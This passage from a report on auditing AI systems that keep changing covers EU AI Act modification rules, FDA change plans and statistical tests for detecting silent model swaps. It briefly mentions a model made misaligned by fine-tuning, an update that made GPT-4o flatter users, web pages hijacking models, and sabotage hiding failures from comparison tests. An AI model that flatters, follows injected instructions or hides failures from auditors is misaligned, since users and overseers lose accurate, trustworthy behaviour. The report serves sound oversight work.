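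Small updates raise a problem that examples can't solve. Suppose regulators set a threshold of 1.0 on the capability distance, and a developer releases five updates that each move the profile by 0.3 in the same direction. If the developer compares each update with the version before it, none comes near the threshold. Compared with the version that the auditor tested, the fourth update is already over it:

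0.3 × 4 = 1.2

CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial change, although it notes the extra burden. An auditor is less likely to miss such a change if she always compares a new version with the one she examined.

Under the EU's Blue Guide to product rules, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect. This works well when an engineer can see that new brakes don't affect a machine's wiring, but AI developers often can't tell which aspects a change has left unaffected. For example, the effect of effort on GPT-6 Astra's scores depended on the harness, so replacing the harness would have invalidated an earlier finding about effort.

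Nobody has had to apply the definition in practice yet. A delay that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their designs change significantly. Providers of these older systems will therefore have an incentive to describe a redesign as minor.

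### One third of the original compute

This scheme doesn't fit general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude well. They usually have no single intended purpose and have not gone through a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for measuring a modification. The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind them, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one.

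The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued in July 2025, treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run. Anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), notes that fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model under this approach. GPT-4o therefore remained one model through all five of its major personality updates.

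The European Commission still expects the developer to keep its documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk, to assess that risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. So two versions can be legally the same model even though the developer has to assess the later one again. An auditor should not treat their shared legal identity as evidence that her findings about the earlier version still hold.

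Other companies that modify a model come under a different rule. In the Commission's view, they become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses the computing spent on the modification:

training compute for the modification > ⅓ × training compute for the original

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would have covered modest changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones.

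A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fallback threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Oddly, the same modification can then be treated differently depending on what the modifier knows or can estimate. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 1% of the original compute, far below the usual threshold of a third. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it exceeds the fallback threshold and becomes a provider.

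The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. According to its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most businesses can adapt models without taking on a large developer's paperwork. The FAQ also states that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who should do the paperwork, but it was never meant as evidence that smaller modifications are safe, and an auditor would be wrong to use it that way.

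### Approving changes in advance

American medical regulation has gone furthest in exempting changes planned in advance. Makers of medical devices normally need new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 amendment to the law, they can submit a predetermined change control plan asking the FDA to approve certain changes in advance. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

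Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on brain scans and catches 92% of cases. It wants to extend the software later to two more brands of scanner. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The company describes the planned modification. It will retrain the software on scans from the two new brands and send the same update to every hospital.
2. It writes a protocol that covers where the new scans will come from, how engineers will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how hospitals will receive it. Here, the new version might have to catch at least 92% of bleeds on every brand, without more false alarms, in scans that the engineers did not use for training.
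3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the modification, including the chance that better results on the new scanners will come at the expense of the old ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and, if satisfied, authorises both.
5. The company retrains the software and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without a new application. If it fails, or if the company wants to make a significant change outside the plan, the plan gives no permission.

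This works because the device performs one task. Doctors can establish whether a patient was bleeding, the company can collect a test set that resembles the scans hospitals will take, and everyone can agree beforehand on what would count as a worse version. A general-purpose model has no comparable test set. A plan that made passing OpenAI's standard tests the condition for release would have allowed the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

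A developer could try to prove in advance a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for this and doubt that one will appear soon.

Plans can be inadequate even for narrow devices. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and passes the score to other systems that advise on anaesthetic doses and monitor patients on the ward for deterioration. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different from those the other systems were tested on, so the ward monitoring system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

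An AI developer could still use such a plan for the parts of its product that resemble a narrow device. A filter that detects requests for help with explosives performs one task and has a measurable error rate, so the developer and auditor could agree on a permitted range for its threshold and the tests each new setting must pass. The plan would not cover the model behind the filter.

### Triggers that developers set for themselves

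American state laws on frontier models leave more of the decision to the developer. California and Illinois require transparency reports for "substantially modified" models, but California's act doesn't define the phrase. Large developers must instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. An auditor can hold a developer to its own criterion, but two developers may treat the same change differently and both comply.

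Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, had a more concrete test for systems that make decisions about things such as jobs and loans. The test covered deliberate changes that create a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination. It is easier to apply than "substantial" because it specifies the harm, but it would not cover a change that made a model better at hacking.

Developers' first safety frameworks included numerical triggers for repeating tests. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to repeating its tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that also accounts for better algorithms, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 included a trigger at a twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase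 and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. No developer showed that its multiple was right, and the range from two to six suggests that they were partly guessing.

These numbers were designed for a time when capabilities grew mainly through larger training runs, and they are very insensitive to smaller changes. If a developer keeps training a model in rounds that each use 5% of the original compute, and algorithms don't improve, the total takes 20 rounds to double and 60 to quadruple. The three-month time limits were more useful to an auditor because they required new tests even when compute had barely increased.

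Later frameworks rely more on judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers new frontier models. It also covers changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as significant new features, if earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic's, in force since February 2026, is built around regular reports on the risk from its models as a group. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined.

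That criterion is the closest of these to an auditor's own, because it starts from the earlier conclusion and the reasons for it. But it is partly circular, because a developer often can't know that performance has materially improved without running the tests that the trigger is supposed to call for. A compute trigger avoids this problem, since engineers know how much computing they plan to use before they start. Triggers based on judgement also leave the decision to people who may want to launch soon.

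### Four changes, four verdicts

The table applies some of these tests to four changes. It assumes that an outside company makes the change, since the one-third rule could not apply otherwise. For substantial modification, it also assumes that the company uses the model in a high-risk system. The last column shows what the criterion in OpenAI's 2025 framework would require if OpenAI itself made the change.

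| Change | Measured behaviour | One-third compute rule | Substantial modification | OpenAI's 2025 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights for cheaper serving | Depends on the result and on a threshold nobody has set | Not new: little or no training | Only if unplanned and compliance suffers, for example through lower accuracy | Probably no new review |
| New web tool | Outside the test: the model is unchanged | Not new: no training | Likely if unplanned and it brings new risks | Review if the earlier reports no longer apply |
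| Looser safeguard threshold | Outside the test: the model is unchanged | Not new: no training | Likely if unplanned and it weakens a required protection | Review if the report on safeguards no longer applies |
| Further training with 5% of the original compute | Depends on the result and on a threshold nobody has set | Not new: 5% is below a third | Only if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Review if capabilities rise significantly |

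Under the one-third rule, no row contains a new model, but an auditor of configured systems would find a new audited object in every row. Both answers are correct for their own purposes, but an auditor can't tell from either one how much work to repeat.

The conflict is sharpest for the web tool and the looser safeguard. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat tools and scaffolds as outside the model, and by the same logic a separate filter is outside it too. But if a filter that used to stop 98% of dangerous requests now stops 94%, an attacker's chance of success on a single attempt has tripled, from 2% to 6%. The developer has used no training compute, and a test of the weights alone would give the same results as before.

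Fine-tuning shows that compute can also be a poor guide when the weights do change. The Commission reasons that training compute is typically proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. If the size stays the same, the ratio of compute is therefore roughly the ratio of data. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples of insecure code to make GPT-4o misaligned. Suppose each example had 500 tokens and the original model had learned from 15 trillion. Then the share is:

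(6,000 × 500) ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.00002%

The fine-tuning would have to be more than 1.6 million times larger to reach the one-third threshold. OpenAI has not published the real figures for GPT-4o, but no plausible correction would bring the fine-tuning up to that threshold.

The amount of compute used to change a model is a better proxy for new capabilities than for lost safety. A developer usually needs a lot of compute to teach a model a difficult new skill, so a very large training run is decent evidence that its capabilities have grown. But someone modifying the model can remove much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests for a few cents. An auditor can therefore sensibly start again after a large training run, but she should never assume that a small one requires no action.

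She can get further by asking which of her conclusions each change could affect. After the safeguard change, her tests of the bare weights remain valid, but she has to repeat the tests of the filter and of the whole product. Adding the web tool also leaves the bare-weights results valid, but she needs to run new tests for misuse and for whether a malicious web page can take control of the model. Compression most likely makes the model somewhat less capable, so an earlier finding that it couldn't carry out an attack will probably still hold, but she needs to recheck a finding that it reliably refuses to help. After further training, she should presume that any finding about the weights may no longer hold, even if the new data were harmless and covered a single subject.

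If the developer makes all four changes in the same month, she has to test them together, because the newly trained model may be more willing to follow instructions it finds on a web page, and the looser filter may let the result through.

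## Detecting changes and carrying findings over

An auditor can decide which tests to repeat only if she knows something has changed. Developers do not announce every change, and companies that host other people's models often announce even less. So she first has to find out whether the model in use is the one she audited. If it isn't, she has to work out whether her finding still holds.

She will get little help with the first task from public documents. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two listed which snapshot each alias currently points to. None published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering her requests is the one described in the safety report. One researcher did all the scoring,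 so small differences between companies mean little. The finding that no company offers such a check is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting it. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or banned some competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside testing.

An outsider therefore has to judge a model's identity from its answers.

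### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a standard statistical problem in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester needs a reference, which could be published weights that she runs herself or answers she saved from the audited version. Using the same prompts for both, she compares several answers per prompt from the reference with several from the service in question. Her null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the chosen task, the reference and the service give each possible answer with the same probability. She rejects it if the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

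She measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose the prompt asks for a letter, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the service answers each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and one of each also match with probability 0.5. The distance is:

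0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

The distance between the two distributions of answers would be zero if the probabilities were the same. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues line up two texts and count the positions at which they agree, a measure related to the Hamming distance. To learn how large a distance chance can produce, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, measure the distance between the piles, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, she rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

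In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a compressed or watermarked model about three times in four. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. The change was detectable even in one model that the researchers had trained on code and tested on Wikipedia passages.

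Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one version of Llama, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Eleven of the 31 (35%) gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said that no provider had learned of the work before publication.

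A failed test shows that the answers differ, but they may not be worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A passed test is harder to interpret because the measure can miss a serious change. Suppose a model answers questions about medicines with "safe, take" or "unsafe, avoid" equally often, and a faulty update makes it answer "safe, avoid" or "unsafe, take" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the Hamming-based distance is zero, even though the old and new models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they chose the measure because more complete ones need far more answers.

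Cai and colleagues had less success with the test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Its power against compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is no better than rejecting at random. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software. An auditor should therefore first try the test on two copies she knows are identical, served in the same way as the product.

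### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some APIs return each token along with the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model computed for that position. These logarithms carry far more information than the token alone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to build a very cheap test. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities. These wobble from request to request, because other customers' traffic and differences between chips affect the arithmetic, so she repeats the request and takes averages. For n different tokens, her measure of change is:

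S = (|change in average log probability of token 1| + ... + |change for token n|) ÷ n

She then shuffles the samples as before to see whether S is larger than chance would produce.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and is used by many customers, because it changes the weights much less.

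The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached through the marketplace OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the test harder, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got nearly the same sensitivity from ordinary answers. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most probable token. But for a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are practically tied, and rounding and server noise determine which one the model picks. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model gives only one of the two answers.

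The tester finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping any that produce more than one answer. She asks each of five border inputs 50 times to get a reference. Later she asks each one three more times. If two tokens are tied and nothing has changed, three answers to one prompt will all be the same with probability:

2 × (½)³ = 25%

A single prompt has a 25% chance of giving a false alarm, which is far too high. The chance that all five prompts give one together is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so the auditor averages the shift across the five.

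The table gives the cost of checking one endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The last row comes from a later experiment with nine models, so its AUC isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Test | What the tester must be able to see | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Short answers | 0.878 | $332 |
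| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One token at zero temperature | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The later experiment also ran model equality testing at zero temperature, which was a fairer test of the method. The method then reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year.

An AUC of 0.9 is good, but it is not an error rate. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every hour (8,760 times a year), would raise about 88 false alarms a year on one endpoint. When the 2025 team watched 189 endpoints for more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At those rates, there would be about a hundred false alarms for every real change.

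The researchers avoided this by setting strict thresholds. In 2025 they counted a change only if S jumped at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. In 2026 they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and counted a shift only if it followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints met that condition, and the shift at one of them matched an entry in Together AI's public log, which recorded that requests for a small Mistral model now went to a different, larger one. Most of the other detections remain unconfirmed. The 2025 team asked four providers about suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

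Strict thresholds miss brief faults. For example, the old instructions that made Grok echo extremist posts in July 2025 were live for 16 hours, so a daily test that waits four days to confirm a change would have missed them.

Border inputs may also not work on the strongest models. The method needs the first token a model produces, and a reasoning model's first tokens are part of its reasoning, which a provider can hide. The method failed where providers did so, as Amazon did for OpenAI's two open-weight models. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried, but they tested only cheap endpoints, so this doesn't show that the method would work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

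### When the tests disagree

Many customers buy access to models through relays, resellers that pass requests on to several developers. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by asking a model to choose among a few letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern helps identify the model. The test uses five such questions and 250 requests, and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents once the tester has a stored reference. It combines the results of the five questions into one approximate p-value, so that a large difference on one question counts even if the other four show none.

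Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models when the relay completely replaced one model with another. Detecting a complete swap is easier than detecting one step of fine-tuning. They also found that changing the settings could make the test reject an unchanged model, and that the size of this effect varied between models. The tester can't tell from the answers alone whether a new model, a hidden prompt or a search tool caused the rejection.

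Such a rejection is a false alarm if the auditor's conclusion was about a set of weights, but it is correct if her conclusion was about a configured system, because the system is no longer the one she examined.

The same ambiguity probably explains some of the disagreement in *AgentProv* (2026), which compared three tests on nine endpoints. The first was model equality testing. The second was the rank-based test proposed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), in which the tester runs a genuine copy of the model and checks where the service's answers rank among the copy's. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread out evenly. The third, AgentProv's own test, examines which tools a model chooses to use. AgentProv's test accepted seven of the nine endpoints as genuine, the rank-based test accepted two, and model equality testing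 accepted one.

Some of the providers appeared to be adding hidden system prompts, which change a model's wording more readily than its choice of tools. For one Llama model, only the rank-based test detected a difference, possibly just because the provider and the tester stored the weights at different numerical precision. An auditor who reports that a model "passed an identity test" should therefore name the test, since a different test could have given the opposite result on the same day.

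An auditor with inside access can do better than any of these methods. As *DiFR* (2025) notes, the rank-based test and model equality testing only check that answers fit the right distribution. If the developer reveals the random seed it used to choose the tokens, an auditor who has the weights can work out which token the genuine model would have picked at each step and compare it with the one in the answer.

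### Hashes and attested hardware

With the developer's help, the auditor can also detect changes without statistics. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier. Changing a single weight out of a trillion gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The auditor can record the hash of the weights she tested and later compare it with the hash of the weights in use.

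The difficulty is knowing which weights a distant server has loaded, since a company could send her the hash of one file while running another. Attested hardware addresses this. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The auditor sends the server a fresh random number, so that the company can't reuse an old reply.
2. A protected part of the chip computes hashes of the software and weights that the server has loaded.
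3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those in her report.

The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer, and she learns only about the servers that took part. If a router sends 5% of requests to other machines, she won't find out unless those machines also have to sign or customers' software connects only to servers that sign.

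Cryptographers have worked on proofs that would remove the need to trust a chip. According to the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, a system called zkLLM can prove that an answer came from a particular model, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A newer method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation, but both methods require the provider to cooperate.

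A hash identifies a model's weights but doesn't describe their behavior. Models whose weights differ only by negligible rounding have different hashes but can give the same answers to every question anyone asks. Products can also share the same weights and behave very differently, as Fable and Mythos do. The auditor can extend the method by hashing the system prompt, filters and serving software along with the weights. A match then means that she is examining the same configured system, and her old results apply about as well as they ever did. But a mismatch shows only that something is different, and every routine software update would cause one.

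### Why a passed test does not carry over rare failures

Suppose there has been an update, and the auditor would like to keep her earlier finding instead of repeating months of work. It would help if she could show that the new version behaves almost like the old one. How much this helps depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of answers:

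TV = the maximum, over all sets of answers A, of |probability of A under the old version − probability of A under the new version|

The answers that count as failures are one such set. Whatever they are, the two versions can't differ on them by more than the maximum, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + TV

Say she ran 3,000 trials of the old version and saw no failures. By the same calculation as for the 60 sampled variants, she can say with 95% confidence that the old version's failure rate was at most about 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Suppose she also has a comparison that rules out any shift of more than 5 percentage points. Her bound for the new version is then:

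0.1% + 5% = 5.1%

Her guarantee has weakened from about one failure in 1,000 to one in 20, which is close to useless for a finding about dangerous medical advice. Her confidence is also lower, because when two statements are each 95% certain, the certainty that both are true is only guaranteed to be 90%.

This is the worst case. Most updates spread their effects over thousands of harmless choices of wording, so the whole shift is unlikely to fall on the failures, but the comparison can't rule that out. A new version could match the old one in 95% of conversations and give dangerous advice in the other 5%, and the bound would then be nearly exact. Deliberate sabotage could produce this pattern, and so could an ordinary fault that affects only one kind of question.

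A more sensitive comparison doesn't rescue the idea. Take the simplest case, where the tester compares how often two versions answer yes to a question that each answers yes about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ at the 5% level, she needs roughly this many answers from each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ δ² ≈ 3.92 ÷ δ²

Detecting a shift of 5 points takes about 1,570 answers. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points, which she would need to do to keep her bound near 0.1%, takes about 3.9 million. These figures cover only one yes-or-no question, whereas total variation concerns every possible set of answers. Rerunning the original 3,000 trials on the new version would take less than a thousandth as much sampling and would answer the question directly.

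Passing one of the published equality tests guarantees even less than a 5-point bound. The medicine example had a Hamming-based distance of zero but a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible, because the old and new versions had no answers in common. Log-probability tracking and border inputs are much more sensitive, but they measure only the first token after a few odd prompts, and no known formula converts a finding of no change there into a limit on failures elsewhere.

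A detected change also doesn't show that the old finding is wrong. An update that made every answer slightly more polite could push the total variation distance between the old and new output distributions close to 1 without causing any new failures. Whether the change is material is a separate judgement.

The detection tests are best used as alarms. They take few enough resources to run all the time, and Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of this kind to cover the parts of a system that change fastest. When the tests detect a change, the auditor repeats the tests behind her most important conclusions, starting with those about rare and severe failures. General benchmarks are a poor substitute for these repeated tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) compared several versions of language models and found that tests targeted at particular areas of risk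 could reveal regressions that overall scores missed, although the paper describes its evidence as exploratory.

An auditor can more easily carry over a finding about common behaviour than one about rare behaviour. If the old version of a system answered 80% of tax questions correctly and the new version scores within 5 percentage points of that on the same questions, the new rate is at least 75%, which may be all a customer needs to know.

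### Agreeing on the updates in advance

So far the auditor has had to deal with whatever change the developer made. A small body of theory asks what she could promise if she knew beforehand which changes were possible. It concerns classifiers, which give one of a few fixed answers, and mostly one measure of fairness called statistical parity. For a bank's loan software, this is the gap between the approval rates of two groups:

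gap = |share of women approved − share of men approved|

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) aims for "manipulation-proof" audits, which a company can't cheat by changing its model afterwards. It assumes that the auditor knows what family of models the company uses. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose credit score is above some cut-off, and the auditor looks for it by submitting test applications. She finds that a score of 640 fails and 641 passes. The bank may later change its software, as long as the new model belongs to the same family and gives the same answers to her test cases. The new cut-off must then also lie between 640 and 641, so the software approves almost exactly the same people and the gap in approval rates between groups can hardly change.

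Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that requiring a company to preserve its model's answers to the auditor's test cases protects the finding by effectively forbidding updates. The auditor needs about as many test cases as it would take to reconstruct the model, so any model that preserves all those answers is practically the same as the old one. That might suit a regulator who suspects fraud, but not a bank that wants to replace its old formula with a more accurate one.

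Ajarra and Basu propose that the company tell the auditor which models it might switch to, a set they call the strategic class. This set need not include the current model, and the auditor doesn't have to know what kind of model the current one is. She gets a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, estimates the gap, and looks for models in the strategic class with the same gap. The company can switch to any of these models, which Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class, without invalidating her finding.

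In weak auditing, the auditor has to find one model in the class whose fairness gap is as close as possible to the current model's, within a margin ε and with probability at least 1 − δ. In strong auditing, the auditor has to find all the models that preserve the gap and no others. If a bank is considering 1,000 specific models, weak auditing gives it one safe replacement, while strong auditing gives it the full list of safe ones. "Safe" means only that the gap stays the same, so if the current model is badly unfair, the approved replacements are too.

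For weak auditing of a finite class, the number of cases she needs is at most on the order of:

18 ÷ ε² × ln(8 × number of models ÷ δ)

With 1,000 models, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 86,000 cases. With a million models, it is about 136,000. A thousandfold increase in the number of possible updates therefore raises the number of cases by less than 60%. The margin has a larger effect, since halving it quadruples the number of cases.

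But many families of models are infinite. A cut-off can take any value, and a line can pass through a scatter of points in endless ways. Theorists usually measure the complexity of such a family by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three well-placed points on a plane into yes and no in all 2³ = 8 ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all 16, so the VC dimension of straight lines on a plane is 3.

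An auditor of statistical parity doesn't need to distinguish all eight labellings, because several have the same effect on the two groups. Approving one of two women, for example, has the same effect on the gap whichever woman it is. Ajarra and Basu define the SP dimension, which counts only labellings that treat the groups differently. For three points, two from one group and one from the other, their formula gives:

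2³ + 3 − 2² − 2¹ = 5

The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of this number, so here it is about 2.3 rather than 3. It never exceeds the VC dimension, and the number of cases needed for weak auditing grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension. They prove that a class is weakly auditable if and only if its SP dimension is finite.

They also prove that if the strategic class has an infinite VC dimension, no finite number of cases is enough for either weak or strong auditing. The auditor can still measure the current model's gap by ordinary sampling, but she can't certify in advance which possible updates would preserve it. No auditor can therefore provide this certification to a company that reserves the right to make any change at all.

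A finite dimension can be enormous, and a bound that grows with it may require more cases than anyone could collect. Ajarra and Basu are therefore a little too reassuring when they consider the infinite case mainly theoretical because real models have finitely many weights.

Their small experiments used records from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and a dataset of school pupils' results. The current model was a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted factors, and the planned replacements were either small neural networks or random forests, which combine many decision trees. These classes are too large to search completely, so the researchers sampled a limited number of models from each. With 1,000 cases, their estimate of the share of sampled models that preserved the gap was accurate to within half a percentage point. They write that the error in the gap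 itself stayed below 0.005, but their table for 1,000 cases gives 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the pupils. An error of 2.3 points may be tolerable for a first check but would matter if the legal limit on the gap were, say, 5 points.

### What the auditor of a language model would have to know

To use these results, an auditor must know in advance which property she is protecting, which groups it compares, what population of cases it applies to, and which models the developer might adopt. The bank can provide all of this information, but a language model's developer would struggle to provide most of it.

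The set of possible updates is the hardest part. OpenAI couldn't have listed the models that its next round of post-training might produce, and a class broad enough to include them all would be too complex for the theory to yield useful results. A chatbot's output is also a problem because it is text, whereas a bank's software outputs yes or no. Someone has to turn the text into a decision before an auditor can measure a gap. Users also choose their own prompts, often without revealing which group they belong to, so auditors have no settled population from which to draw cases.

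The acceptable margin of error also depends on how common the event is. Approvals are common, so an approval rate that is off by a percentage point or two is still usable. For a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, the same error would be ten to twenty times the rate itself. Ajarra and Basu think their framework suits language models because these change so often, but they leave that application to future work.

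The theory could be useful sooner for filters. A filter that scores each request for danger and blocks those above a threshold works like the bank's cut-off rule and also has a VC dimension of 1. If the developer commits to changing only the threshold, within a stated range, the auditor could in principle work out which thresholds keep the gap in blocking rates between, for example, English and Arabic requests close to the one she found. The commitment would end if the developer retrained the filter.

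### Testing a system that changes during the audit

An audit of a large developer can take months, and OpenAI changed its text models about once every two weeks in 2026. The auditor may begin with one version and finish with another, so she wants to keep testing throughout and stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

An ordinary test at the 5% significance level assumes that the auditor fixed the number of trials beforehand and looked at the result once. If she checks every day and stops when the result looks significant, her chance of a false alarm grows with each check.

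Chugg and colleagues, in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), solve this problem for fairness audits of classifiers with a method based on betting. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to text by scoring each answer for the behaviour of interest. The auditor can also set a tolerance to avoid alerts about trivial shifts.

In a simplified version, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Each day she gives new prompts to both the audited version, which the developer has kept, and the current one. On each prompt, she bets half her money that only the current version will fail. Her money grows by half if only the current version fails, shrinks by half if only the audited version fails, and otherwise stays the same. If the current version is no worse than the old one, these bets can't make money on average, and the chance that she ever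 reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however often she checks. So if she reaches $20, she can reject, at the 5% level, the claim that the current version is no worse.

If the audited version never fails, she needs eight failures of the current one:

1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1 and 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6

If the current version fails on 10% of prompts, this takes about 80 prompts on average.

The method remains valid when the system changes partway through, but early results can delay detection. Suppose that in the first month the audited version failed three times while the current one did well, shrinking the auditor's dollar to 12.5 cents. After a bad update, she will need 13 failures instead of eight. She could start again with a new dollar whenever she knows that the developer has changed something, and running the detection tests alongside would help her know when to do so. But each new dollar adds another chance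 of a false alarm. With eight versions, the overall chance could reach 40%, and to keep it at 5% she would have to wait each time until the dollar grew to $160.

If the auditor never reaches the target of eight failures, that isn't evidence that the versions are equally safe. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, reaching it takes about 8,000 prompts on average. She can send that many chat questions in an afternoon, but she can't run AISI's simulated network attack 8,000 times in that period.

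## Setting the audit period when systems keep changing

An auditor of a changing system has to say when her conclusion applies, whatever testing method she uses. Customers of cloud companies are used to reports that cover either a single date or a period of six or twelve months. An auditor of AI can also issue a conclusion that holds until an agreed event occurs, or for as long as automated checks keep passing.

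| Arrangement | What the conclusion covers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The system as it was on that date | At the first change after that date |
| Fixed period, such as a year | The versions in use, or the company's procedures, between two dates | At the end of the period |
| Event-triggered review | The system from the audit until an event on an agreed list | When such an event happens |
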